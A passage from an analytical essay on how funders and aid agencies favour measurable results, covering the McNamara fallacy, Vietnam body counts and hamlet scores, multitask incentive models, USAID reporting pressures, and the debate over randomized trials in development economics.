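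The experiment on promotions suggests describing every attribute in the same format as a remedy. Using only words discards precision. Using only numbers requires an evaluator to put figures on effects she can estimate only roughly, then shrink those figures to avoid the optimizer's curse. Chang and colleagues suggest making information without numbers easier to compare, but they had not yet tested this. Hsee's experiment with CD players suggests adding a typical range beside each figure, which worked even for people who saw only one option.

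Comparison is also a limited remedy for the evaluability bias. It works best when options share an attribute, as two life-saving charities do, and helps less when a donor is choosing between bed nets and cancer research. It also does not reveal effects that nobody has estimated. A list of charities ranked by deaths averted per dollar makes deaths averted easy to judge, but it does not help people judge the effects it omits. If someone already ignores those effects, better comparison may strengthen the habit.

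The charity experiments did not vary how soon a charity's benefits would arrive, so they provide no direct evidence of a preference for near-term work. Quantification fixation would favour such work if near-term effects more often come with numbers. The evaluability bias may have the opposite effect, since donors who judged one charity on its own focused on overhead, which is not a benefit, and neglected lives saved, which is a near-term and countable effect.

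### From the public to professional grant-makers

The participants in the charity and quantification experiments were mostly online workers and members of the public, and Hsee's were students. Hsee and colleagues mention similar reversals among MBA students, who are closer to professional life. But those students were judging hypothetical job offers for themselves, which is different from allocating someone else's money.

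The evaluability bias should be weaker among experts. Hsee and colleagues stress that ease of evaluation depends on what the evaluator knows, so a score on a business-school admission test is easy for an admissions officer to judge and hard for a stranger. A GiveWell analyst who has compared many programmes knows whether $4,500 per life saved is good, even when she sees only one estimate. Her advantage is limited to fields with such benchmarks. A foundation that funds both malaria prevention and scientific research will have more benchmarks for malaria, and its staff could give more weight to malaria results because they are easier to judge, as Hsee's students did with the torn cover.

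Foundation staff who review applications in rounds can compare them, while staff who approve grants as they arrive judge each one more in isolation. Experienced staff still remember earlier applications, so few professional decisions are as isolated as those in the experiments.

Expertise may help less against quantification fixation. In the national sample, Chang and colleagues measured people's comfort with numbers on a six-point scale. For someone of average comfort, the shift toward the charity with the better numerical score was about 30 points, and each further point on the scale added about 10. Scores on a test of numerical ability made no significant difference to the shift. If the same holds among professionals, the analysts who are most comfortable with numbers would be the most prone to the bias.

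That extrapolation is uncertain because it relies on differences among members of the public choosing where to send a dollar. Professionals have more at stake, more time and colleagues who may disagree. In the experiments, the effect persisted with real money and with a forced ten-second delay, but ten seconds is much shorter than months of review. Boards may also demand figures from grant-makers, whatever the grant-makers' own habits of judgement. A direct test would give programme officers the same applications, with the expected results in figures for some officers and in words for others, and compare the grants they recommend.

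## How reporting to funders and superiors favours what can be counted

Boards and legislatures often demand figures from the people who spend their money. This can push work toward countable results even if nobody gives numbers too much weight, because staff tend to do what they have to report on. The usual example is the American war in Vietnam, which gave rise to the term "McNamara fallacy".

### The McNamara fallacy

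The social scientist Daniel Yankelovich coined the term "McNamara fallacy" in a 1971 speech to a marketing conference. He described four steps. First, a manager measures whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. The manager then disregards what is hard to measure or gives it an arbitrary number, next presumes that it is unimportant, and finally says that it doesn't exist.

Robert McNamara was president of Ford Motor Company before serving as US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. *The McNamara Fallacy*, a post by Jono on the blog Sketchplanations, recounts that Yankelovich gave Ford research on small cars during McNamara's time there. The company dropped the findings about what small cars meant to people and kept the less significant demographic figures. McNamara reportedly did the same in government. In a story from 1962, Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, told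 him that his list of measures for the Vietnam War lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, and McNamara pencilled it in, then erased it because he could not measure it.

Restricted evaluation does not require this mistake, because an evaluator can bracket an effect without thinking it small. Lansdale believed he could judge villagers' feelings, at least roughly. If he was right, those feelings were assessable, and an evaluator comparing options on all their assessable effects would have had to include them.

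### Body counts

American commanders hoped to reach a "crossover point", at which the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, would lose more people to death and defection than they recruited. The US Army therefore used the number of enemy dead as a measure of success.

Douglas Kinnard, a retired general turned historian, later sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, according to War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College. According to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, nearly two-thirds said that officers had often inflated the body count, and one wrote that many commanders filed false reports to avoid losing their posts. These recollections don't show how large the inflation was. The national totals may have been about right, because many communist soldiers died where no American or South Vietnamese unit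 could count them.

The body count may also have changed how soldiers fought. In 1970, an internal report by the Army's general counsel found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation that emphasis on the body count led troops to break the rules on when they could fire. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues later studied similar incentives in Colombia and found that they led to civilian deaths.

Headquarters relied on the body count less than is commonly believed. An article in War on the Rocks, drawing on the historian Gregory Daddis, says that commanders in Saigon knew its limits and used many other measures. The worst inaccuracies and perverse incentives arose among units in the field.

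### Hamlet scores

One of those other measures was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States and South Vietnam began in 1967 to track security in rural settlements. At first, American district advisers graded hamlets from A to E on their own judgement. Two studies in 1968 showed that these grades did not always match actual conditions, so a consulting firm designed a more objective version. Advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy. A computer turned the answers into 19 partial scores between 1 and 5, rounded each to a whole number, and combined them into one grade.

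Planners considered the grade when deciding where to send air strikes. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) used the rounding of scores to study the strikes' effects. A partial score of 4.4999 became a 4 and one of 4.5001 became a 5, so nearly identical hamlets could receive different grades. Hamlets just below a threshold were more likely to be bombed than those just above it, although the two groups had been similar beforehand. In a 1969 pilot, the computer produced grades but planners did not receive them, and the thresholds made no difference.

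Bombing made security worse. Going from no strikes to the average level raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, where the average chance was 38%. It also lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points and the chance of access to primary school by 16 points. The damage then lowered the hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely. These estimates apply to places where the grade changed the decision to bomb, not to targets that planners would have bombed anyway on good intelligence.

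David Donovan, who served in Vietnam, claimed in a memoir that overworked advisers collected the data hastily and raised the scores over time to suggest progress. If advisers had generally falsified scores in this way, Vietnam would mainly be an example of corrupted data. Dell and Querubin doubt that the practice was general, because scores tended to fall over the period they studied. They also found similar effects of bombing in opinion surveys and in military records that other people had collected.

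The questions behind the hamlet scores covered politics and economics as well as security, and from 1970 Vietnamese interviewers also asked samples of villagers what they thought of the government and the war. But planners lacked an estimate of what bombing did to a hamlet. A low grade meant that a hamlet was insecure, and planners assumed that bombing would help. Daddis likewise blames leaders for relying on summary statistics without working out what they implied about policy. McNamara had left office by the time planners used the scores to guide strikes.

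The story of Lansdale's x-factor is an example of omission, the body counts are an example of corruption, and the hamlet scores were good data that officials misread. Only omission resembles restricted evaluation, and the evidence for it is an anecdote. It is also hard to say how much the choice of measures mattered. The Marines favoured small units living in villages and development projects, and they measured progress in such work. The Army favoured firepower, and it counted bodies, days of large operations and ammunition spent. Near the boundary between their regions, the Viet Cong attacked hamlets less on the Marine side, and people in the Marine region thought better of the Americans. But each service probably chose measures that suited the strategy it already preferred.

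### Why a bonus can do harm

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of what happens when a worker has several tasks and her employer can measure only some of them.

Suppose an aid officer works 40 hours a week regardless of pay. She vaccinates children and trains nurses at the local clinic, but her agency can count only the vaccinations. Without a bonus, she divides her time equally between the two tasks. Each dollar of bonus per hour of vaccination leads her to move five hours a week from training to vaccination. The tasks depend on each other, since nurses need vaccines to give, and vaccination stops when the officer leaves unless there are trained nurses to continue it. Suppose, then, that the value of her work is the product of the hours she spends on each task.

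| Bonus per hour of vaccination | Hours vaccinating | Hours training | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $1 | 25 | 15 | 375 |
| $2 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| $4 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each increase in the bonus makes the agency's figures look better but reduces the value of its work, so it is best to pay no bonus. This is true even though vaccination is valuable and the agency counts it accurately.

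The result depends on how the officer divided her time before the bonus. If she disliked vaccinating and spent only 10 hours on it, the value would be 10 × 30 = 300, and a $2 bonus would raise it to 400. The result also depends on her total hours being fixed. An officer who worked only 20 hours, split equally, would produce 100. If a bonus persuaded her to add ten hours of vaccination without cutting her training, she would produce 200. So rewarding a measured task does the most harm when people were already working hard and dividing their time sensibly.

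A promotion, a grant renewal or avoiding a hostile audit has the same effect as a cash bonus if it depends on the measured task.

Staff can also raise a count without doing the work, as the generals said happened with the body count. Suppose a donor pays a health district $10 for each additional child vaccinated. The district vaccinated 1,000 children last year and 1,100 this year, but reports 1,500. The donor pays $5,000 for 500 additional children, but only 100 were added, so the real cost is $50 each. The programme looks five times as cost-effective as it is, so it may outrank one whose results nobody counts.

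Shrinkage does not remove this error, because it allows for random noise, while the inflation consistently pushes figures up. An independent household survey could reveal the error, since families gain nothing by exaggerating. In Vietnam, the opinion surveys similarly served as a check on figures from the military's own advisers.

### The counter-bureaucracy

Andrew Natsios, who headed the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in the early 2000s, argues in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010) that reporting demands have pushed American foreign aid toward what can be counted. He borrows the term "counter-bureaucracy" from the political scientist William Gormley for the auditors, budget offices, contract regulators and congressional committees that oversee the agency. In his view, the easier a programme is to measure precisely, the less it does to transform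 a country.

He divides the agency's work into delivering goods and services, building local institutions, and discussing reforms with governments. Delivery, such as handing out bed nets, produces countable results that the agency's own staff and contractors control. The other two take years and depend on the cooperation of people in power. An aid group can immunize children successfully by itself, but helping a health ministry do it is slower and more likely to fail.

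His main evidence is the budget. Health programmes grew from about 6% of US foreign aid in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. Programmes for the rule of law and good governance received 8% in 2009, or 4% excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. He also says that demands for controls and short-term results shrank the programme that agency staff considered their most successful, which gave scholarships to officials and civic leaders from poor countries. It granted 17,000 to 18,000 scholarships in the 1980s and fewer than 1,000 a year by 2010. The earlier figure may be a total for the decade rather than an annual number, in which case the fall was much smaller.

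Health aid may have grown for other reasons, several of which Natsios mentions. No lobby in donor countries opposes fighting disease, whereas environmental groups and farm lobbies oppose agricultural aid. Health programmes also threaten local elites less than governance programmes do. And some of the money may have gone to health because health programmes save many lives for their cost, as the figures for bed nets suggest. His theory predicts a rising share for countable work, but a sensible preference for what works would also produce one.

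Natsios recalls that Herbert Beckington, the agency's Inspector General from 1977 to 1994, attacked long-term development projects for missed deadlines and incomplete paperwork. Natsios argues that such delays are normal when local people help to run a project, and that a project that finishes exactly on schedule has probably left them out. Beckington did not go after the emergency relief programmes, which Natsios ran for part of that time, even though they often worked in war zones, where money is hard to track. Natsios came to think that their quick, visible and measurable results protected them. He had a stake in the dispute, but if he is right, managers had a reason to prefer work with countable results regardless of what it achieved.

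The pressure also favoured early results. In late 2001, Natsios, who was under heavy pressure for quick results, asked his health staff how long a planned network of Afghan clinics would take to show measurable gains. They told him at least six or seven years. The agency funded the clinics anyway, so the pressure did not always determine its choices. By 2008, the death rate among children under five had fallen by 26%.

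### Field discretion and project success

The political scientist Dan Honig has tested whether such pressure makes aid projects less successful. In *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2018), he argues that agencies differ in how much they fear the politicians they answer to. An agency whose managers worry about the next parliamentary inquiry needs figures to show, so it sets targets for field staff and leaves them little freedom. USAID, for example, had about 500 standard indicators for its projects, which it later cut to about 200.

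In his account, tight control leads staff to produce whatever the targets count, as Holmström and Milgrom argued, and stops them from using what only they know. He imagines a training project for young people run with a country's Minister of Youth and Sports. After a year, the minister falls out with the prime minister and looks likely to be dismissed. An alert officer would quietly bring in career civil servants so that the project could continue without him. But she could not prove to headquarters that the minister was about to lose his job, and an officer with fixed targets may have neither the freedom to act nor any reason to follow local politics.

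Such knowledge matters more where conditions change quickly, so Honig expects agencies with tight control to do worse, relative to the others, as countries become less predictable. An earlier version of the study, *Navigation by Judgment* (Honig, 2014), used evaluations of over 14,000 projects by nine agencies, and the later one uses over 9,000. According to the Center for Global Development's *Penny Wise, Pound Foolish*, the earlier version measured unpredictability with an index of state fragility, and agencies' autonomy with expert surveys and the agencies' answers to an international survey on aid practices.

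As Honig predicted, tight control went with worse project performance, particularly in less predictable countries. The agencies' own evaluations supply the measure of success, and some agencies may grade themselves generously. Comparing the same agencies across many countries is therefore better evidence than comparing their average scores. A generous agency would score higher everywhere, which would not explain why the gap between tightly and loosely controlled agencies changes with the country. The finding would still be misleading if agencies with more freedom graded themselves more generously in unstable places, where outsiders find it harder to check. USAID is not among the nine agencies Honig names as sources of his data, so his comparison does not directly test Natsios's claims about it.

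The study also concerns how well projects went, not which projects agencies chose. It supports the claim that reporting can make a given project worse. Natsios's budget figures are more relevant to the claim that reporting shifts money toward projects with countable results, but they are weaker evidence.

### What managers lose without counts

Honig accepts that giving field staff freedom has drawbacks. They may pursue private benefits or their own plans, favour some groups over others, or make honest mistakes. Without figures, a manager may be unable to tell an officer who is patiently building up a ministry from one who is doing nothing. Where a task follows a standard recipe and the targets match the agency's aims, he expects tight control to improve results. *Choices, choices*, an IGC reply to his book, adds that he assumes staff are motivated when he argues for discretion, and it recommends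 better hiring. The case of the 20-hour officer also suggests that motivation matters, since a bonus helps when staff would otherwise do too little.

Some of the evidence against counting also supports it. Officials replaced the first hamlet grades because they relied on the judgement of people on the spot, which was unreliable. The detailed data that followed were good enough for Dell and Querubin to show, decades later, that bombing had backfired.

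Measurement has also helped governance programmes. In 2005, while Natsios was in charge, USAID commissioned a study of its spending on democracy and governance over 20 years. Researchers from Vanderbilt University and the University of Pittsburgh compared the spending with two standard indices of democracy and found a significant positive effect, while other kinds of aid had none. The effect often appeared several years after the money was spent. USAID could therefore measure work that Natsios describes as hard to measure, provided it waited and looked at many countries together. Annual reports on single projects would have missed much of the benefit.

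He also credits President George W. Bush's malaria programme, which has clear numerical outcomes, with substantially reducing malaria in the countries it covered. That fits the view that measurement improves delivery, though malaria programmes may be easier to run well.

### Why knowing better is not enough

Colin Powell, who served in Vietnam and later became Secretary of State, described the secure-hamlet reports and body counts as work that "we knew was nonsense, even as we did it." Unlike people with quantification fixation, he and his fellow officers knew the numbers were misleading but kept reporting them.

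Reporting rewards people for what they can prove to someone else. Honig uses the term "soft information" for knowledge that a skilled observer can use but nobody else can verify. An officer who sees a minister's position weakening can assess the danger well enough to act on it, but her manager has only her word for it, and the legislators who fund the agency do not have even that. An effect that staff can assess in the field can therefore be left out as reports move up to managers and funders, even though everyone involved agrees that such effects matter.

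Natsios notes that the agency faces stiff penalties for breaking reporting rules, but none if its staff stop talking to local officials and business people about reform. An officer who ignored the figures to do more valuable work would face the consequences alone. American law reinforces this imbalance. As Honig explains in a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to assess their performance in "objective, quantifiable, and measurable form".

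Each person may therefore be choosing sensibly while the agency ends up with a set of projects that its own staff would reject on reflection. Presenting the figures better would do little to help an officer who already sees the problem. The funders and superiors who receive the reports would have to change their requirements, for example by accepting later results or an officer's unverified judgement.

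Natsios thinks some foundations have adopted the same habit of counting everything, although the pressure should be weaker for a foundation that is funded by its own endowment and does not report to a legislature.

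## The dispute over randomized trials in development economics

Some funders also care about the method that produced a number. In *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, an essay on The India Forum's website, the economist Angus Deaton recalls discussing a series of development trials with a senior funding manager at a large foundation. The manager admitted that the results had limited application and that some were probably wrong, but he still preferred randomized trials because he thought them more rigorous than any other method.

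Economists who base development policy on randomized trials are nicknamed "randomistas", a term some of them use themselves. Their critics say a preference for trials has drawn research, and perhaps money, toward programmes that are easy to test.

### How a trial estimates an average effect

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether an extra teacher raises a school's test scores. Nobody can observe the same school's scores both with and without the extra teacher. Comparing schools that already have extra teachers with schools that don't could mislead, because richer districts may hire more of them. So the ministry picks 100 of its 200 schools by lottery to get an extra teacher. Rich schools are then equally likely to land in either group, as are schools that differ in any other way, including ways the ministry doesn't know about. If the chosen schools later average 56 points and the rest 52,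 the estimated average effect is 4 points.

Chance still affects the result. If scores vary between schools with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the difference is √(10²/100 + 10²/100), or about 1.4, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.8. Martin Ravallion's *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?* (2020) describes a Danish study in which researchers randomly divided 860 elderly people into two groups, without their knowledge, and gave neither group any treatment. After 18 months, the groups' death rates differed by an amount that chance would produce only about three times in a thousand.

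Some of the chosen schools may also fail to hire a teacher. If only half hire one, 4 points is the average effect of offering a teacher. If the offer does nothing for schools that don't hire, the average effect on those that do is 4/0.5, or 8 points. Schools that expect to gain most may be the most eager to hire, so the effect on the others may not be 8 points.

An average can also hide losses. The same 4-point average could come from a gain of 12 points in half the schools and a loss of 4 in the other half. The ministry would need more data, such as class sizes, to find out which schools lose.

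### How trials spread

Researchers ran trials in poor countries long before the method became popular. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation's (3ie) database of published evaluations includes a 1981 World Bank study of textbooks and radio lessons in Nicaragua. In the mid-1990s, Michael Kremer and his co-authors began a series of trials in Kenyan schools. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2019) describes their approach as splitting the question of how to raise human capital, meaning people's skills and knowledge, into smaller questions that field experiments could answer.

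In 1997 the Mexican government began a trial of Progresa, which paid poor families if they met conditions such as sending their children to school. The results were mostly positive and, according to Ravallion, influenced the spread of such payments to more than 50 countries. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan founded the Poverty Action Lab, now called J-PAL, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2003. By 2020 it reported over 1,000 completed and ongoing trials in 84 countries. Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for their experimental approach to reducing poverty.

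The 3ie database holds 133 trials published between 1981 and 1999 and 333 published in 2015 alone. Ravallion calculates that the annual number grew by about 20% a year, more than twice the rate for scientific publishing as a whole. 3ie thought in 2016 that growth might be flattening, but expected later searches to find more studies from recent years.

### Whether trials deserve special status

Deaton and Cartwright (2017), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, argue that the public, and sometimes researchers, trust trials too much compared with other methods. Randomization makes two groups equal only on average over many repeated random assignments. Researchers usually make only one, so the groups in a given trial can differ in ways other than the programme.

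Ravallion gives an example of how a biased study can be more accurate than a randomized trial. A common measure of an estimate's error is its squared bias plus its variance. He supposes a trial with no bias and a variance of 2, and an observational study, in which people choose whether to join the programme, with a bias of 0.5. The observational study is cheap enough to cover twice as many people, which cuts its variance to 1. The trial's error is then 2 and the observational study's is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The observational estimate falls within one unit of the truth 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the trial.

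Extra money helps the trial more than the observational study, because a larger sample reduces variance but not bias. With four times the budget, both methods have an error of 0.5, and with any more than that the trial has the smaller error. The trial also has the smaller error on the original budget if the observational study's bias is more than 1.

The usual defence of trials is that researchers can calculate the uncertainty in a trial's estimate but know rather little about how biased observational studies tend to be. Guido Imbens, an economist who works on methods for establishing causes, has placed randomized experiments "at the very top" of the hierarchy of evidence. Ravallion concedes that little is known about the bias and calls for more comparisons of the two methods in the same setting. He thinks the choice should depend on the case. A researcher who understands why some people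 join a programme, and has data on those reasons, may do very well with an observational study. One who knows little about why people join should prefer a trial if she can afford a large enough sample.

Deaton and Cartwright add that trials need little prior knowledge, which helps persuade a distrustful audience but is a drawback in science, where researchers should build on what they already know. A foundation's board is often such an audience. It can understand random assignment but cannot check a field officer's judgement about a minister's prospects. Boards that distrust such judgements therefore have a reason to favour trials even when an observational study would be more accurate.

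### Whether results hold elsewhere

Deaton and Cartwright also stress that a trial's estimate applies only to the sample in the trial, and that anyone who extends it to another group has to justify doing so. Suppose the schools that gained 12 points in the ministry's trial were the crowded ones, and the rest lost 4. Crowded schools made up half the sample, so the average effect was a gain of 4. In a district where only a fifth of schools are crowded, the average effect would be 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × (−4), or −0.8. A minister who copied the programme there would lower average scores, even though the trial was accurate. She could predict this if she knew that the teachers help by relieving crowding, which is why Deaton and Cartwright want researchers to ask why things work as well as what works.

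In Kenya, a local non-governmental organization gave randomly chosen schools money to hire an extra teacher on a short-term contract, and their pupils scored significantly better than pupils taught by regular civil servants. Tessa Bold and colleagues then ran a larger trial in which the organization managed the programme in some places and the government managed it in others, and scores rose only where the organization was in charge.

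In *The experimental approach to development economics*, Banerjee and Duflo (2008) agree that critics' concerns are real but argue that they are often not specific to experiments. An observational study of one district also leaves doubt about whether its results hold in the next. And in the Kenyan case, a second trial exposed the problem with the first.

Trials may still be more exposed to this problem than other methods. Governments can see a political risk in denying some people a programme by lottery, so researchers often work with non-governmental organizations instead, and the results then come from places where a cooperative organization operates. An organization that hopes to attract funders may also take unusual care during a trial. Ravallion cites a review of 54 development trials published between 2009 and 2014, most of which neither addressed such threats nor gave readers the information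 to do so. He also cites microcredit schemes for which a local observational study predicted the effect better than a trial done elsewhere.

Repeating trials in several places helps, but the results are hard to interpret. An analysis of seven microcredit trials attributed 60% of the variation in their estimates to sampling, leaving 40% that could reflect real differences between places. A policymaker cannot tell from the estimates alone which differences are real.

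Other kinds of evidence can explain a trial's result and so help predict whether it will hold elsewhere. In Argentina, researchers randomly gave people on a public works scheme vouchers for a wage subsidy, and those who received one were more likely to find jobs. Administrative records showed that employers hardly ever claimed the subsidy, and interviews suggested that workers were using the voucher as a letter of introduction. A government that expanded the subsidy because of the trial alone would have expanded the wrong part of the programme.

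### Whether trials ask small questions

In *Randomizing Development* (2019), Lant Pritchett, an economist who has worked in Indonesia and India, objects to the questions that economists use randomized trials to answer. He criticizes an open letter to Bill Gates, who had been promoting chicken ownership as a way to reduce poverty in Africa. In the letter, Chris Blattman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that cash might do more good per dollar. He proposed a trial with a few thousand people in six countries to compare versions of both, and called the answer "the best investment we could make to fight world poverty". Pritchett calls this madness. He thinks that poverty falls mainly because whole countries become more productive and better governed, and that hardly any leader of a large developing country would list chickens, or studies of chickens, among the country's priorities.

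He calculates the value of research by multiplying three factors: the chance that a study produces usable knowledge, the chance that the knowledge changes what people do, and the gain if it does. A trial of livestock grants with a 0.5 chance of a usable result, a 0.2 chance that anyone acts on it, and a gain of 100 would be worth 10. Research on economic growth with a 0.01 chance of each and a gain of a million would be worth 100, but if both chances were 0.001, it would be worth 1.

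Pritchett reports that most randomistas accept that the gains from growth are far larger, but say that research on growth has almost no effect on growth, so trials are the better choice because they achieve something. The dispute then depends on how likely each kind of research is to succeed, and nobody has measured either probability. An evaluator who counted only assessable effects would have an estimate for the livestock trial but none for the research on growth, so she would favor the trial by default.

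Defenders of trials also deny that small questions are a weakness. Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer (2016) point out in *The Influence of Randomized Controlled Trials on Development Economics Research* that many of policymakers' questions are about causes, such as what computers in classrooms would achieve or how price affects demand for preventive health products. A health minister who has to set that price needs the answer whatever happens to growth. Trial data can also answer questions that the trial was not designed to answer. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used data from Progresa to model families' decisions and found that moving the subsidy toward higher levels of schooling would increase its effect.

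Ogden (2020), in *RCTs in Development Economics, Their Critics and Their Evolution*, argues that the RCT movement has answered its critics mostly by changing its practice and seldom by replying to them. A contributor to the Center for Global Development rejects the complaint that there are too many impact evaluations (studies that estimate a programme's effects by comparing outcomes with and without it), arguing that there are still very few relative to the number of programmes and open questions.

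### Late and large effects

Randomized trials can measure more than quick, local results, though with some difficulty. If they could not, a funder who insisted on them would favour near-term work whatever question she asked.

A trial's two groups remain comparable after the programme ends, so researchers can return to them years later, as they did over twenty years with people who had taken part in a Kenyan deworming trial as children. Long follow-ups get harder with time because participants move away or die. If one group loses different kinds of people from the other, random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable. Many programmes also eventually reach the control group, which leaves no untreated group for comparison. Trials do not necessarily settle disputes either. Pritchett notes that the argument over whether deworming is cost-effective grew so heated that it became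 known as the "Worm Wars".

Most trials stop early, which matters when a programme's value depends on how long its benefits last. Banerjee and others tested a programme in six countries that gave very poor households livestock or other assets, cash and training, based on the work of the Bangladeshi organization BRAC. Three years after the transfers, incomes were higher in five of the six. By Pritchett's figures for those five, the programme cost $4,545 per household and raised household income by $344 in the third year. If later gains count for 5% less with each year of delay, that gain has to continue every year for about 22 years to repay the cost, and a trial that ends in year three cannot show whether it will.

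Researchers can sometimes run trials at the scale of a government programme, as with Progresa and Bold's study in Kenya. Scale also helps researchers measure effects that spread between people. Ravallion and colleagues tested whether a film could teach Indian villagers their rights under a public employment scheme. People who had not seen the film could hear about it from neighbours, so the researchers chose whole villages by lottery rather than individuals. They then needed a model of who chose to watch in order to separate the effect of seeing the film from the effect of living near people who had.

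The number of units limits the size of the effects a randomized trial can detect. In the ministry's trial, 100 schools in each group gave a standard error of 1.4 points. If a policy works only on whole provinces and there are five in each group, with the same standard deviation of 10, the standard error is √(100/5 + 100/5), or about 6.3, and the trial could not reliably distinguish a real effect of 4 points from chance. A policy that applies to a whole country, such as an exchange rate, leaves no units within the country to randomize.

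Careful evidence is rare even for programmes that already run at scale. Amanda Glassman and colleagues looked at 250 evaluations of large health programmes for a book on global health successes. According to a Center for Global Development report of an event, 50 of the evaluations used rigorous methods to attribute results to the programme, and only three of those estimated cost-effectiveness. So a funder who ranks large programmes by cost-effectiveness would have had very little evidence to use, even in health.

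### Which programmes get studied

Ravallion's main complaint is that randomization suits some programmes much better than others. It works best where participants are easy to identify, results come fairly quickly and the effects don't spill over to non-participants. Cash transfers and school supplies meet these conditions, but a port or a tax reform does not. If researchers insist on trials, he says, they will know a lot about the first kind of programme and little about the second.

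For example, forest owners who cut down trees ignore the damage from the warming they cause, and economists have long proposed taxing such damage. Governments control taxes and would resist assigning them by lottery. Researchers in Uganda therefore tested payments to owners who left their trees standing, which a local organization could make without the government. The trial was useful, but it tested a different policy from the one economists had proposed.

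Ravallion believes that both researchers and officials contribute to the skew. Researchers look for something to randomize and change the question if they can't find anything. Officials decide which of their programmes to open to study, and may choose those where a bad result would do little political harm.

Cameron, Mishra and Brown (2015), in *The growth of impact evaluation for international development*, counted 2,259 evaluations published from 1981 to 2012, including both trials and non-randomized studies that constructed a comparison group in other ways. The table shows selected sectors, and a study can fall into more than one.

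| Sector | All evaluations | Used randomization | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, nutrition and population | 1,476 | 1,228 | 248 |
| Education | 521 | 304 | 217 |
| Social protection | 341 | 139 | 202 |
| Agriculture and rural development | 219 | 45 | 174 |
| Water and sanitation | 94 | 68 | 26 |
| Urban development | 19 | 3 | 16 |
| Economic policy | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Energy | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Transport | 9 | 2 | 7 |
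| All sectors | 2,259 | 1,499 | 760 |

The trials are far more concentrated by sector than the other studies. Health accounts for 82% of the trials and 33% of the rest. Urban development, economic policy, energy and transport together account for 0.3% of the trials and at most 7% of the rest. Ravallion's argument predicts this pattern.

But 7% is also low. Even without the randomized trials, evaluations of roads, power and economic policy would be rare in the database. Any impact evaluation needs a comparison group, which is hard to find for a national railway or an interest rate. The database also leaves out descriptive research and studies of whole economies, so it understates how much is known about these sectors.

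The dominance of health also began before the randomistas. Of the 132 evaluations published before 2000, 107 appeared in health journals, where randomization was normal. As economists took up trials, the research broadened. Evaluations dealing with subjects outside health made up 54% of the total from 2000 to 2009 and 58% from 2010 to 2012. Sabet and Brown (2018), in *Is impact evaluation still on the rise?*, extended the count to 4,205 evaluations up to September 2015. More than half were still in health and education, but studies had begun to appear in sectors that had none before.

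Trials also make up less of development economics than the argument over them might suggest. David McKenzie found that they accounted for only 10% of development papers in 14 journals. Ravallion replies that the randomistas' influence lies in how other people have come to rank methods. Data on the World Bank's impact evaluations support his view. Randomized designs made up 19% of the evaluations begun before 2005, 57% of those begun in 2005 and 2006, and more than 80% of those begun between 2007 and 2010.

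The Bank's own evaluators examined these studies in 2012. Ravallion says their report documents a seemingly poor fit between the evaluations and the Bank's priorities, but the World Bank summary of the report describes the evaluations as "largely aligned with sector strategies and project objectives". The Bank had also come to rely on outside trust funds to pay for evaluations, and its evaluators acknowledge in the report that donors' preferences affect how staff can use the money.

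Ravallion suspects that researchers neglect projects whose benefits come late and that favouring trials makes this worse, but he says he has not seen evidence on how evaluations are distributed by the duration of benefits. He offers a reason for the neglect that is unrelated to randomization. The manager of a project pays for its evaluation, while most of the lessons benefit later projects run by other people. She gains even less from a study whose results come after she has left.

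### Whether money followed the research

Counts of evaluations show where researchers worked, but they include no budget data, so they cannot show that trials moved spending. Testing that would mean comparing what funders spent on testable and untestable programmes before and after trials became common, and separating the effect of the trials from other reasons for any change.

Progresa is the best example of a trial influencing spending, since many governments adopted similar payments after its results came out. About half of the evaluations published on Mexico before 2013 concern such payments, so the trial seems to have attracted more research too. This is consistent with the feedback loop in which evidence attracts money, which then produces more evidence. However, governments had other reasons to like the policy, and nobody has estimated how many would have adopted it without the trial.

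Other evidence suggests that trials have little influence on governments. Arvind Subramanian, formerly the Indian government's chief economic adviser, struggled to name a trial that had helped him with the policy questions he faced, even though India has more evaluations than any other country. When journalists in the United States were covering the six-country livestock trial, Pritchett had an assistant search the local media in those countries, and the assistant found no mention of it. Blattman's *Lant Pritchett’s fondest 10th birthday wishes to the Poverty Action Lab* quotes Pritchett calling the movement's success "entirely faith-based", because no rigorous evidence supported its promise that such evidence would lead to better policy.

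These are only a few anecdotes, mostly from a critic of randomized trials, but they create a problem for the critics, because trials that governments ignore cannot have distorted government budgets. Pritchett's complaint is better understood as being about researchers, who devoted their effort to questions he thinks matter little.

Natsios describes a rise in health's share of US foreign aid between 1995 and 2008. The largest jump in published impact evaluations, 63% in one year, came between 2008 and 2009. Earlier health trials may have contributed to the rise in health's share, but most of the evaluations in the database appeared afterward, so they cannot explain it.

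Researchers' choices about what to study have more influence on a donor who pays only for programmes that have passed a trial. Up to the end of 2012, she would have found 1,228 trials in health, two in transport and none in energy or economic policy, so those choices would have determined what she could fund. Some funders narrow the field further by also using existing evidence to choose what to test. In 2018 the Arnold Foundation, an American philanthropy, invited proposals for trials of social programmes and gave explicit preference to those with highly promising prior evidence. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for failures, but a programme that nobody has studied would struggle to qualify for the trial that could provide its first evidence.

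## Tested aid programmes compared with economic growth policy

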